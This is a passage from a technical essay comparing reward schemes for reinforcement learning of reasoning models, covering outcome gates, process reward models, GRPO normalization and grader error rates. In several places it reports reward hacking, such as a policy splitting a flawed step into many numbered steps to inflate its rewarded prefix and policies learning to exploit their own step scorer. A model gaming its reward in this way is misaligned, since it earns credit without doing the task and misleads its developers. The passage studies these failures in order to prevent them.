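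StructReward uses simple rules instead of a learned scorer to compare the numbers, expressions or short phrases that the steps arrive at with those in the reference steps. The process score is therefore hard to raise with fluent text, and irrelevant steps lower it. However, the rules don't check how a step gets its result, so "By symmetry, both numbers are 5" would match a reference step that derives the same 5 properly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a valid solution by another method may also lose credit because its intermediate results differ.

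The formula also allows a shortcut that the paper doesn't discuss. It counts the share of the attempt's own steps that match the reference, so an attempt with only one step, stating the right answer, would earn the maximum if the last step of the reference has the same result. The reported gain of 4.0 percentage points over the original models doesn't show how well the reward works on its own, because the full method includes several other kinds of training.

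### Paying for the answer only if every step is verified

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested the reverse rule. An attempt gets its outcome reward only if every step is verified:

R = outcome if all steps are verified, and 0 otherwise.

In the example group, a perfect verifier would pass only the sound solution, giving it an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other three −0.58. Training would therefore penalize the solution that reaches the right answer through an unjustified jump as much as it penalizes the clumsy failure.

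The team could apply this rule because they generated the problems themselves. Each problem is a network of quantities that depend on one another, presented as a story about, for example, the animals in a zoo. A program reads the model's solution and checks each quantity's value and which quantities the model used to calculate it. A correct value with a wrong derivation fails this check, unlike in StructReward.

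The models were very small, with 100 million parameters. They were trained on problems with 11 to 14 arithmetic operations and tested on problems with up to 20, where a problem counted as solved only if the answer and all the steps were correct. Including step verification in the reward raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 4–5% on those with 15 to 20 operations. A weighted mix of 20% outcome and 80% step accuracy worked well, and the strict rule, which credits steps only if the final answer is right, also brought substantial improvements. The models whose reward included step verification had an advantage over the outcome-trained model because their reward was close to the test's criterion. The test is a fair way to measure valid reasoning, but the results don't show that these models would also give more right answers.

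A rule that rewards a right answer only if every step passes the verifier can reject many sound solutions when the verifier makes mistakes. If it wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, a sound solution with ten steps passes only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and one with twenty steps 36% of the time. The rule also makes rewards rarer. Suppose a policy gives the right answer in 25% of its attempts, but only half of those are sound. With groups of eight attempts, the share of groups in which no attempt earns anything rises from 10% to 34%. Scoring errors do less harm under an outcome gate, because they lower the reward for a right answer without removing it.

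### When every answer is right

As the policy improves, it produces more groups in which all the answers are right. According to Fan and colleagues, an advantage of their gate is that the process scores still differ in these groups, so the policy can keep learning which successful attempts were better reasoned. But in these groups the process scores alone determine the update, as they do without a gate when every attempt fails.

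Suppose four right attempts have process scores of 0.80, 0.82, 0.81 and 0.79. Their mean is 0.805 and their standard deviation only 0.0112. After GRPO has divided by it, the advantages are

−0.45, +1.34, +0.45 and −1.34.

The last attempt, which scored 0.03 less than the best one, gets a stronger push downward than either wrong attempt in the earlier gated group. Scores of 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 would have produced the same advantages. Under GRPO, a tiny difference in scores that may be only scorer noise can therefore have the same effect as a large difference in quality.

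Rewards of 0 and 1 don't cause this problem. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative size of updates by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, proves this and shows that fractional rewards have no such limit. In one of its runs, combining fractional rewards with division by each group's standard deviation made training diverge after about 850 steps. A run that also controlled length remained stable, so the paper describes its result as a worst case.

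*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives that, for a given amount of noise in the rewards, the smallest possible error in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards. If the standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.01, this minimum error becomes a hundred times larger.

Purely random errors favor no particular kind of solution, so one might expect them to cancel out over many groups. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model. In two control runs, they kept the outcome reward but gave the right answers random process scores. Accuracy on OlympiadBench was only 37.4% and 38.5% at the end of training, compared with 43.0% for outcome rewards alone. A meaningless score can apparently do lasting harm even if wrong answers never receive it. (Their method compares right answers with one another in mixed groups as well, so the damage didn't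 come only from all-right groups.)

Scores that are systematically wrong may be worse than random ones. In *HaPRL*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained models to find details in large images by zooming in on them. A judge compared each search with the way a person had searched the same image, and the reward was the outcome multiplied by the judge's score. One model's average accuracy was 44.26% with this reward and 33.98% with outcome rewards alone. When the team paired each search with a person's search for a different question, accuracy dropped to 28.63%, below the 31.36% from before reinforcement learning. Only right answers could earn a reward in any of these runs, but the model still learned a bad way to search when the judge compared its searches with the wrong ones.

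The simplest remedy is to leave out the division by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, one of the variants compared in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), does this. The advantages in the all-right group would then be −0.005, +0.015, +0.005 and −0.015, while those in the mixed group would stay close to 1 in size. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved results with noisy, finely graded rewards and made little difference with rare but reliable ones. The drawback is that real differences between right answers are no longer magnified either, so in the example, a gap of 0.1 between the sound solution and the unjustified jump would stay at 0.1.

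*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* describes the compromise of dividing rewards by their standard deviation over the whole batch of problems. Rewards from different problems then share one scale, and a group with nearly equal scores gets a small update. Training with fractional rewards kept improving results under this method, although dividing by each group's own standard deviation worked better with one of the models.

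In StructReward, Li and colleagues still divide by the group's standard deviation, but they skip groups where it is below 0.0001 and limit advantages to the range from −3 to +3. Neither safeguard would help here. The standard deviation of 0.0112 is more than a hundred times the threshold, and in a group of eight, the size they use, no advantage can exceed √7 (about 2.65) in magnitude, so the limit never takes effect.

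### Comparing right answers only with one another

Tan and colleagues set out to solve the other problem, that a right answer with bad reasoning earns nearly as much as a sound one. They calculate two advantages and add them:

A_total = A_outcome + A_process.

The first advantage is the usual GRPO one for the outcome reward. The second compares each correct attempt's process score with the mean and standard deviation of the correct attempts only. This second advantage is zero for wrong attempts and for an attempt that is the only correct one in its group.

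In the mixed group from before, the outcome advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The two right attempts have process scores of 0.9 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so their process advantages are +1 and −1. The totals are:

- sound solution: +2;
- unjustified jump: 0;
- both wrong attempts: −1.

Training no longer encourages the jump, and the wrong attempts still can't profit from fluent text.

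Separate normalization has this effect only with the gate. *GDPO* (2026) also normalizes each reward separately before adding the results, but it does so over all the attempts in the group. With the ungated scores in the example, that method would give the fluent failure −0.31, an even milder penalty than the −0.43 from the plain sum.

On OlympiadBench, the 7-billion-parameter model's best accuracy was 51.3% with Tan and colleagues' method, 46.3% with outcome rewards alone, and 46.7% with the outcome multiplied by the process score. The team offers two explanations for the weak result from multiplication. The first is that in groups with both right and wrong answers, the differences between them outweigh the process score. The second is that in groups with only right answers, those with similar scores get almost no advantage. Only the first can be correct, because in an all-right group the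 multiplied reward is just the process score, and GRPO turns it into exactly the same advantages as the team's method does. If the improvement over multiplication isn't due to chance, it must come from mixed groups.

The method makes the policy depend more on the scorer in those groups. If the sound solution had scored 0.80 and the unjustified jump 0.81, the sound solution would have received a total of 0 and the jump +2. The same scoring error would have made little difference under ReCode's gate. A scorer like ReCode's, which ranks the sound reasoning higher in only 62.6% of pairs, would often make this error.

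Tan and colleagues used a language model with access to a reference solution as their scorer, and it could give only 0, 0.5 or 1. Such coarse marks reduce the amplification of tiny differences, since attempts of similar quality usually get the same mark and no process advantage. On 332 right answers to MATH problems, the scorer's marks agreed with those of three human annotators 94.6% of the time. But the annotators had given about 72% of these answers full marks, so a scorer that always gave 1 would have agreed with them that often. The answers also came from the model before training, so this check didn't test whether the scorer remained accurate once the policy had adapted to it.

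The control runs provide better evidence that the marks were useful. With the real marks, accuracy was still 49.7% at the end of training. When the team rewarded right answers for their length instead, accuracy reached 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%. In a separate experiment, a larger scorer with five possible marks raised the best result to 54.7%. Its instructions reserve a mark of 0.25 for solutions whose right answer doesn't follow from the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right answer only "by symmetry" should get that mark.

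## Can failed attempts be used without rewarding them for sounding right?

An outcome gate keeps a fluent wrong answer from earning process rewards, but it also discards any sound steps in a failed attempt. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, used a PRM to find the first mistake in each of 3,000 failed attempts by a 4-billion-parameter model. In 88% of them, at least one sound step came before the mistake, and the sound part averaged 34% of the steps. If another attempt in the group succeeds, GRPO makes these sound steps less likely along with the mistake. If every attempt fails, GRPO gets no training signal from them.

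*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across saved versions of its models, between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and relative test performance. This suggests that all-failed groups matter, but it doesn't show that the wasted groups caused the poor results, because a weak model fails more often whatever the reason for its weakness.

In such groups, any preference among the attempts has to come from something other than the outcome check, usually a step scorer. *CoRPO* (2025) argues that a failed attempt should never get a positive advantage, which GRPO allows as soon as failures can earn different rewards. A strict ban, however, would also stop a developer from reinforcing the sound steps in a failed attempt. Researchers have drawn the line in different places, and their methods differ mainly in how much they leave to the scorer. (*Learning from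 Failures* (2026) takes another route and turns the policy's failed attempts into training signal for correcting mistakes.)

### Comparing failures with one another

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called PROGRS. It adds a process term to the usual outcome advantage:

A_i = A_outcome,i + λC_i.

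For a right attempt, C_i is simply the attempt's process score S_i, which combines the PRM's scores for its steps. For a wrong attempt,

C_i = S_i − mean score of the wrong attempts in the group.

The subtraction, called centering, means that the wrong attempts as a whole gain nothing from the PRM, however fluent they are.

In the paper's example, the problem is to maximize (wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The policy treats all four numbers as equal and answers 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. This step resembles the "by symmetry" step from the earlier example, but here it leads to a wrong answer. The attempt's process score is 0.736 and the group's wrong attempts average 0.643, so its score after centering is 0.736 − 0.643 = 0.093.

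If the group also contains a right answer, the negative outcome advantage will normally outweigh this small bonus. But if every attempt failed, the outcome advantage is zero and the total is +0.093λ. Training then makes the false assumption more likely, which *CoRPO* is designed to prevent. PROGRS at least doesn't divide the process scores by their standard deviation, so small differences stay small. The paper doesn't give the value of λ, so it is hard to tell how large this effect would be.

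Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centering leaves the expected gradient (the average direction of the update) unchanged and only reduces noise. The score function z is the direction in which the model's parameters would move to make a given attempt more likely. It averages to zero over everything the policy might write, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting the same number from every attempt's reward therefore doesn't change the average update.

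PROGRS, however, subtracts the number only from the wrong attempts, and their score functions don't average to zero. If π(o) is the probability of attempt o, then z(o) = ∇log π(o), and π(o) × ∇log π(o) = ∇π(o). Adding this up over the wrong attempts gives

Σ π(o) z(o) = ∇P(wrong) = −∇P(right).

With K attempts and a mean score μ that is treated as fixed, centering therefore adds λμK∇P(right) to the expected gradient, which pushes the model toward right answers.

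We can calculate the size of the effect for a toy policy in which a single parameter controls the chance of success, currently 25%. With the usual logistic formula, the score function z is +0.75 for a right attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. On average, six of eight attempts fail, so their score functions add up to −1.5. If each wrong attempt scores 0.643 and λ is 1, centering adds 0.643 × 1.5 ≈ 0.96 to the expected gradient. Adding 0.643 to the reward for each right answer would have the same effect.

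This makes centering look better as a safeguard, but it makes the results harder to explain. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues also tried subtracting one mean from all the attempts in a group, which should come much closer to leaving the average update unchanged. With groups of four, accuracy on MATH-500 was 63.8% with this version and 74.1% with PROGRS. A gap this large would be surprising if centering only reduced noise. A run with a larger outcome reward and no process scores would show how much of PROGRS's gain comes from the extra push.

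The main experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. With groups of eight attempts, its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 30.7% after outcome-only training and 35.6% with PROGRS. In addition to centering, PROGRS uses a coherence penalty, which lowers the score of any three-step stretch where the PRM's scores fluctuate. The average was 32.2% without centering and 32.5% without the coherence penalty. By this measure, the two parts matter about equally, although the paper calls centering the primary safeguard. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS beat outcome-only training on three benchmarks and did worse on the other three. On AMC 2023, for example, it scored 57.0%, while outcome-only training scored 66.0%.

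### Using the scorer only when every answer is wrong

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use a fallback gate, a rule that turns to the process reward only when the outcome rewards give no signal. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate is ordinary GRPO. If all the answers are right, it does nothing. Only if all of them are wrong does the PRM score the steps. Each step j of attempt i is then credited with its own score r and those of all later steps,

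c_i,j = r_i,j + r_i,j+1 + … + r_i,last,

and its advantage is

A_i,j = (c_i,j − mean of c) / standard deviation of c,

where the mean and standard deviation cover every step in the group.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if all the values of c in a group rise by the same amount or grow by the same factor. They conclude that this removes a common form of reward hacking, in which the policy learns a style that raises nearly every score without improving the answers. But the proof applies only if the style affects every attempt equally. A style usually spreads when only some attempts in a group have it, because those attempts get higher advantages. Once every attempt has it, ordinary GRPO would also cancel a uniform bonus, because it subtracts the mean too.

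The proof also concerns the sums c, not the PRM's scores for single steps. Suppose one failed attempt has two steps and another has six, and the PRM gives every step 0. All the advantages are then zero. If the PRM instead gives every step 0.5, the sums are 1.0 and 0.5 for the short attempt and run from 3.0 down to 0.5 for the long one. Their mean is 1.5 and their standard deviation 0.866, which gives these advantages:

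- short attempt: −0.58, −1.15;
- long attempt: +1.73, +1.15, +0.58, 0, −0.58, −1.15.

The PRM rates all the steps equally good, yet training favors the opening of the longer attempt. Gao and colleagues found the same incentive to pad when they summed step scores, although here it applies only in groups where every attempt failed.

### How reliable are scorers on hard problems?

The fallback gate relies on the PRM for the problems the policy finds hardest, and PRMs tend to be least reliable on hard problems. Agrawal and colleagues multiplied the step scores of each attempt and compared the products for right and wrong answers. The products separated the two reasonably well on MATH-500, less well on OlympiadBench and worst on DAPO-MATH-17k, a harder training set where many right attempts scored low. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of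 DAPO-MATH problems, so the fallback would be needed most on the set where the scores are least reliable. On ProcessBench, too, every scorer in the earlier comparison was worse at finding the first error in solutions to olympiad problems than to grade-school ones.

The comparison may exaggerate the problem because a product shrinks as a solution gets longer. It also doesn't test how well the fallback ranks wrong attempts against one another, which is what the fallback is for. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about results from easier problems, such as those of Agrawal and colleagues, who trained only on GSM8K and MATH.

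### What the gate adds

The table shows the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on six benchmarks after training on MATH.

| Training signal | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcome only, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Outcome only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| One PRM score per attempt, no gate | 10.0 |
| One PRM score per attempt, with the gate | 26.7 |
| PRM step scores, no gate | 21.7 |
| PRM step scores, with the gate (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

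The paper reports an improvement of about 20% for this policy, but that figure averages the relative gains on the six benchmarks. Average accuracy was 3.0 percentage points higher than with GRPO and only 1.2 points higher than with Dr. GRPO, which needs no PRM. More than two thirds of the gain over GRPO comes from AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the paper reports a 12% improvement, while average accuracy rose from 42.0% to 43.6%. Most of that 12% comes from AIME 2024, where the policy solved three of the 30 problems instead of two, a 50% relative gain.

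The gate prevents a lot of damage, especially when the PRM gives one score to the whole attempt. But the versions without the gate had no outcome reward, so they mainly show again how badly training on PRM scores alone can go. In a separate experiment, Agrawal and colleagues added the outcome reward to every step score on all problems. Giving the outcome reward more weight brought no consistent improvement and sometimes reduced accuracy.

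They also trained only on 2,969 MATH problems that the policy still failed on every attempt after one pass of GRPO. Average accuracy on the six benchmarks was 14.9% with GRPO, 23.4% with one PRM score per attempt and 24.7% with VeriGate. This is better evidence that step scores help when the outcome check gives no signal. However, GRPO's 14.9% is far below the 24.8% from training on all of MATH, so training on the hard problems alone may have damaged the policy. If so, part of VeriGate's advantage comes from avoiding that damage.

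To check whether VeriGate had improved the reasoning, the team scored attempts with a second PRM that was trained on Math-Shepherd's data and had not been used in VeriGate's training.

| Training | Score from the training PRM | Score from the second PRM | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One PRM score per attempt, no gate | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The first policy had evidently learned to exploit its own PRM, since the second PRM rated its attempts very low. VeriGate's scores held up better, which suggests less reward hacking. Agrawal and colleagues also conclude that the reasoning improved, but both policies almost never got the right answer, and the comparison has no scores from before training. The second PRM may also be unreliable here, because the scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's data did very badly on the olympiad problems in ProcessBench.

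### Rewarding only the steps before the first mistake

Liu and colleagues trust the PRM with less. They don't use its scores as rewards, only to locate the first mistake in a wrong attempt, which they take to be the first step that scores below 0.8. The steps before it form the good prefix. Each token then gets a value v:

- 1 if the attempt is right;
- α = 0.5 if the attempt is wrong and the token belongs to the rewarded prefix;
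- 0 for all other tokens in a wrong attempt.

The advantage is v minus the group mean of the attempts' average values, with no division by the standard deviation.

Suppose a group has one right attempt and three wrong ones, whose prefixes before the first mistake cover 40%, 20% and 0% of their tokens. Each token has a value of 1 in the right attempt, 0.5 in a prefix and 0 from the first mistake on, so the attempts average 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, with a mean of 0.325. Subtracting the mean gives +0.675 to tokens in the right attempt, +0.175 to those in the prefixes and −0.325 to those from the first mistake on. If the right attempt had been another failure without a prefix, the mean would have been 0.075. Prefix tokens would then have received +0.425 and all others −0.075, so a group still provides a signal when every attempt fails.

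When most attempts succeed, even good prefixes can get a negative advantage. For example, with three correct attempts and one failure whose prefix covers 40%, the mean is 0.8 and the prefix gets an advantage of −0.3. Liu and colleagues found that raising these negative advantages to zero helped an instruction-tuned model but not the base models.

If the PRM flags no mistake in a wrong attempt, every token in the attempt gets a value of 0, so the attempt is not rewarded. But a flaw that the PRM misses can still be rewarded if a later step triggers the threshold. In the example with four positive numbers, the assumption that all of them are equal would be part of the rewarded prefix if the PRM flagged only the next line.

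How often this happens depends on how well the PRM locates mistakes. On 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers, it found the exact step in 63.2% of cases, placed the mistake too early in 25.0% and too late in 7.3%, and found no mistake in 4.5%. Liu and colleagues consider only the late cases harmful, since the others never reward a wrong step. But placing the mistake too early penalizes sound steps, which GRPO would have left alone in a group where every attempt failed. The team also chose the threshold of 0.8 on the same benchmark. On 300 of the policy's own attempts, checked against OpenAI's o1, the PRM placed the mistake too late somewhat more often, in 9.3% of cases.

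The policy soon learned to exploit the rule. It had to number its steps, and splitting a long step that contained a mistake into many short ones moved most of the text into the prefix. A solution to one algebra problem grew to 26 numbered steps, compared with four after training with a corrected rule. The corrected rule does not reward the last part of the prefix, a stretch as long as the problem statement, so extra steps just before the mistake no longer earn reward. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this length by rule of thumb.

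With a 4-billion-parameter base model, average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 33.7% after GRPO, 34.4% with the full prefix rewarded and 35.4% with the shortened one. Part of this gain comes from not dividing by the standard deviation, a change that on its own brought GRPO to 34.0%. The results were nearly the same for α between 0.3 and 0.7, but accuracy fell to 33.0%, below GRPO, when α was 0.9. If a good start earns almost as much reward as a right answer, training does less to push the policy toward finishing correctly.

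The paper also includes a theorem on why prefixes could matter much more on hard problems. In the theorem, a solution is a series of H choices between two options, and only one sequence is right. A policy that starts out guessing needs on the order of 2^H / H attempts to learn the sequence from outcomes alone, because it must first guess the whole sequence. If prefixes earn rewards, it can learn one choice at a time, and the number of attempts grows only slightly faster than H. For H = 20, 2^H is about a million. But the theorem assumes a scorer that always recognizes the first wrong choice, so the gain of less than two points in practice is a better guide to what a real PRM can do.

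### Leaving out attempts on which the scorer and the answer disagree

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, keep the PRM's scores out of the reward altogether. Their method, PROF, draws eight attempts per problem but trains on only four, with as even a split between right and wrong answers as possible. It ranks the attempts by how well the PRM agrees with the outcome:

consistency = (mean step score − penalty) × outcome,

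where the outcome is +1 or −1. The penalty is 10 for attempts with a single step or at least 30 steps, and 0 otherwise. Among the right attempts, PROF keeps those with the highest mean step scores. In one version, it keeps the wrong attempts with the lowest scores; in another, it chooses among them at random. Ordinary GRPO then trains on the selected attempts using only their outcomes.

Suppose four right attempts have mean step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and four wrong ones have 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The first version keeps the right attempts that scored 0.9 and 0.8, each with an advantage of +1, and the wrong ones that scored 0.4 and 0.2, each with an advantage of −1. It drops the wrong attempt that scored 0.9, so a fluent wrong attempt can avoid a penalty but can't be rewarded. For the same reason, PROF gets no training signal from groups in which every attempt failed.

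| Policy | GRPO | PRM scores added to the reward | PROF, right attempts only | PROF, right and wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

These average accuracies on five benchmarks suggest that most of the benefit comes from choosing the better attempts among the correct ones. Using the PRM to choose among failed attempts helped only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and left the LLaMA model less accurate than GRPO did. The PRM came from the Qwen team, and PROGRS, VeriGate and Liu and colleagues also used it, mostly with Qwen policies. Its scores for failed attempts may be less useful for models that write differently from Qwen models.

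Filtering still leaves some pressure to score well with the PRM, because right attempts with higher PRM scores are more likely to be reinforced. When Ye and colleagues drew more attempts per problem while still keeping four, accuracy first rose and then fell, which they attribute to reward hacking. The filter also misses much of the flawed reasoning. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of a base model's right answers. Removing the lower-scoring half of the right answers eliminated 65.9% of the flawed ones, compared with 50% if half were removed at random, and lowered the flawed share from 26.3% to about 18%.

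### Testing a judge's guess against outcomes

Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, let a language model suggest which steps mattered but not how much credit they deserve. Their method, ProVer, trains agents that act over many turns, for example by searching for information or shopping on a simulated website. It works on groups in which between one and three of the eight attempts succeed:

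1. A judge compares the shortest successful attempt with the failed ones and proposes up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference.
2. The system restores the situation just before and just after these turns and lets the current policy continue eight times from each point.
3. If the policy succeeds more often from the later point, the tokens in the proposed turns get a bonus.

The bonus is λ times the difference

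Δ = success rate after the turns − success rate before them.

If two of eight continuations succeed from the earlier point and six of eight from the later one, Δ is 0.5. In a group with two successes, each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75, because ProVer subtracts the group mean of 0.25 but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With λ = 1, the advantage rises to 1.25 for the proposed turns and stays at 0.75 for the rest of the attempt.

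The judge thus uses failed attempts only as a contrast to help it decide which turns to propose. A judge swayed by a confident explanation may propose turns that didn't matter, but it can't award them a bonus by itself. The table gives average success rates on three tasks for policies with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Extra credit | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 54.1 | 60.1 |
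| None, but more attempts per problem | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| Labels directly from a language model | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| Judge's proposal, tested (ProVer) | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Random turns, tested | – | 59.7 |

Both the judge and the test seem to matter. The same language model supplied the direct labels and ProVer's proposals, so the difference between those rows supports testing the model's judgments before acting on them. Testing randomly chosen turns did no better than GRPO, because most of those turns made no measurable difference. On the search task, 19.5% of the random choices led to a bonus, compared with 62.5% of the judge's proposals. ProVer also required fairly little extra computation, with the 4-billion-parameter policy generating between 2% and 17% more text than under GRPO.

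Eight continuations make a noisy test, though. If the policy succeeds half the time both before and after some useless turns, the later point will still show a higher success rate in about 40% of tests. Since ProVer ignores negative differences, unlucky results don't offset these lucky ones, and such turns get an average bonus of about 0.10. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias in an appendix.

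Like other scores based on continuations, the test measures only whether the turns raise the chance of success, so an unjustified "by symmetry" step in a mathematical solution could still earn a large bonus.

Although ProVer ignores all-failed groups, a developer could test the sound part of a failed attempt in a similar way. Liu and colleagues restarted the policy from good prefixes on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. On eight problems, all 32 of the policy's original attempts had failed, but at least one continuation from a good prefix succeeded. The opposite happened on one problem. This doesn't prove that the prefixes helped, because the policy wrote 32 continuations from each prefix, or as many as 1,024 per problem. If its chance of success were 0.5% per attempt, it would fail 32 times in a row 85% of the time but succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts more than 99% of the time. Even so,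 a single right answer found this way would give the developer evidence from the outcome check itself, which a step scorer can't provide in an all-failed group.

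## What happens when the check on the outcome is itself uncertain?

An outcome gate keeps wrong attempts from earning process rewards only if the outcome check marks them wrong. Matching a number or running tests usually catches nearly all of them. But if the task is to prove that x(10 − x) never exceeds 25, a grader has to read the argument, and it will sometimes accept a flawed proof or reject a sound one. Most of the error rates in this section are illustrative, and the next section gives measured rates for proof graders.

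### How many of the accepted attempts are sound?

Suppose 5% of a policy's attempts at some hard problems are sound, and the grader accepts 90% of the sound attempts and 10% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 45 of the 50 sound ones pass, but so do 95 of the 950 flawed ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted attempt is sound is

P(sound | accepted) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32.

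About two thirds of the rewards therefore go to flawed attempts, even though the grader is right 90% of the time. This share depends on the policy as much as on the grader. If half of the attempts were sound, 90% of those the same grader accepted would be sound, so a gate is least reliable on the problems where the policy succeeds least often.

Real graders can do worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in outcome checks. It cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to MATH problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If 5% of the answers were right, only 12% of those it accepted would be right. Error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. Another language model, grading without reference answers, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones.

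A second grader can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first grader's. If an attempt must pass both, 81% of the sound attempts pass but only 1% of the flawed ones. This raises the share of accepted attempts that are sound from 32% to 81%, but it also raises the share of sound attempts that are rejected from 10% to 19%. If the second grader makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it accepts the same attempts, and only 32% of them are sound.

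Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of different models overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. This is close to asking whether a step follows from the previous ones. On 1,000 items, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

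9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. If the nine models had the same error rates but made their errors independently, the majority vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent.

If the two graders in the example had errors correlated at 0.39, among both sound and flawed attempts, they would both accept about 4.5% of the flawed ones (0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09). Only about half of the attempts accepted by both would then be sound. Proof graders' errors may be less correlated than this, because a third of Kohli's items were those on which people disagreed most, and a shared "error" on such items can be a defensible reading.

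### When the gate and the step scorer like the same text

Correlated errors also matter between the gate and the step scorer. Under the gated reward described earlier, an accepted attempt with process score s earns 1 + s (leaving out the reward for format). Let f(s) be the chance that the grader accepts a wrong attempt with that score. The attempt's average reward is then

f(s) × (1 + s).

An error-free gate has f(s) = 0, so wrong attempts earn no reward. Suppose instead that the grader accepts 5% of the clumsy wrong attempts, which have a process score of 0.2, and 30% of the fluent ones, which have a score of 0.9. A clumsy wrong attempt then earns an average reward of 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06, and a fluent one earns 0.3 × 1.9 = 0.57. The table compares this with other kinds of check.

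| Check on a wrong attempt | Clumsy earns | Fluent earns | Gain from fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free gate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate that accepts 10% of both | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Gate that accepts 5% and 30% | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Same grader as in the row above, but no gate | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.95 |

A gate whose errors are unrelated to fluency removes most of the incentive to make wrong attempts sound better. If the gate and the step scorer favor the same text, more than half of the incentive remains. A gate protects the policy only to the extent that its errors are independent of the step scorer's, so using one model for both jobs loses much of that protection. Kohli found overlap among judges from seven model families, which suggests that switching to another company's model may help less than a developer would hope, although the study compared judges with one another rather than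 a gate with a step scorer.

GRPO can amplify a grader's false positives on hard problems. If 5% of attempts are sound, about two thirds of groups of eight contain none. An error-free grader would reject every attempt in these groups, giving each zero advantage, but a grader that accepts 10% of flawed attempts passes at least one in 57% of them. If exactly one passes, it gets the largest advantage possible in a group of that size. If the false positive rate rises with fluency, that attempt will often be one of the most fluent.

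### Why random errors mostly slow learning

A policy can improve even when two thirds of its rewards go to flawed work, because flawed attempts are so common. In the example, the average reward is 0.14 overall, 0.9 for sound attempts and 0.1 for flawed ones. Training strongly reinforces the flawed attempts that happen to pass, but on balance it makes flawed attempts slightly less likely, because their average reward is below the overall average.

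Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, develop this argument into a theory called RLVεR. Its central quantity is

J = true positive rate − false positive rate,

where the true positive rate is the share of sound attempts that pass. In the example, J = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For large groups, the average GRPO advantage of sound attempts exceeds that of flawed ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version, the share p of flawed attempts then changes at the rate

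dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, flawed attempts gradually disappear. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is negative, flawed attempts take over. Errors in the check thus affect how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, as long as J stays above zero. Rad and colleagues observed the same turning point when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards.

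The theory also predicts that false negatives slow the final stage of learning, with p eventually falling in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is training time. When nearly every attempt is sound and the check accepts all sound work, rewards hardly vary, so dividing by σ strongly magnifies the few remaining differences. If the check randomly rejects some sound work, σ stays larger and the differences are magnified less.

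Training runs that would reach the same endpoint with unlimited training can still differ after a realistic amount. According to Gupta and Joshi, the Python model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

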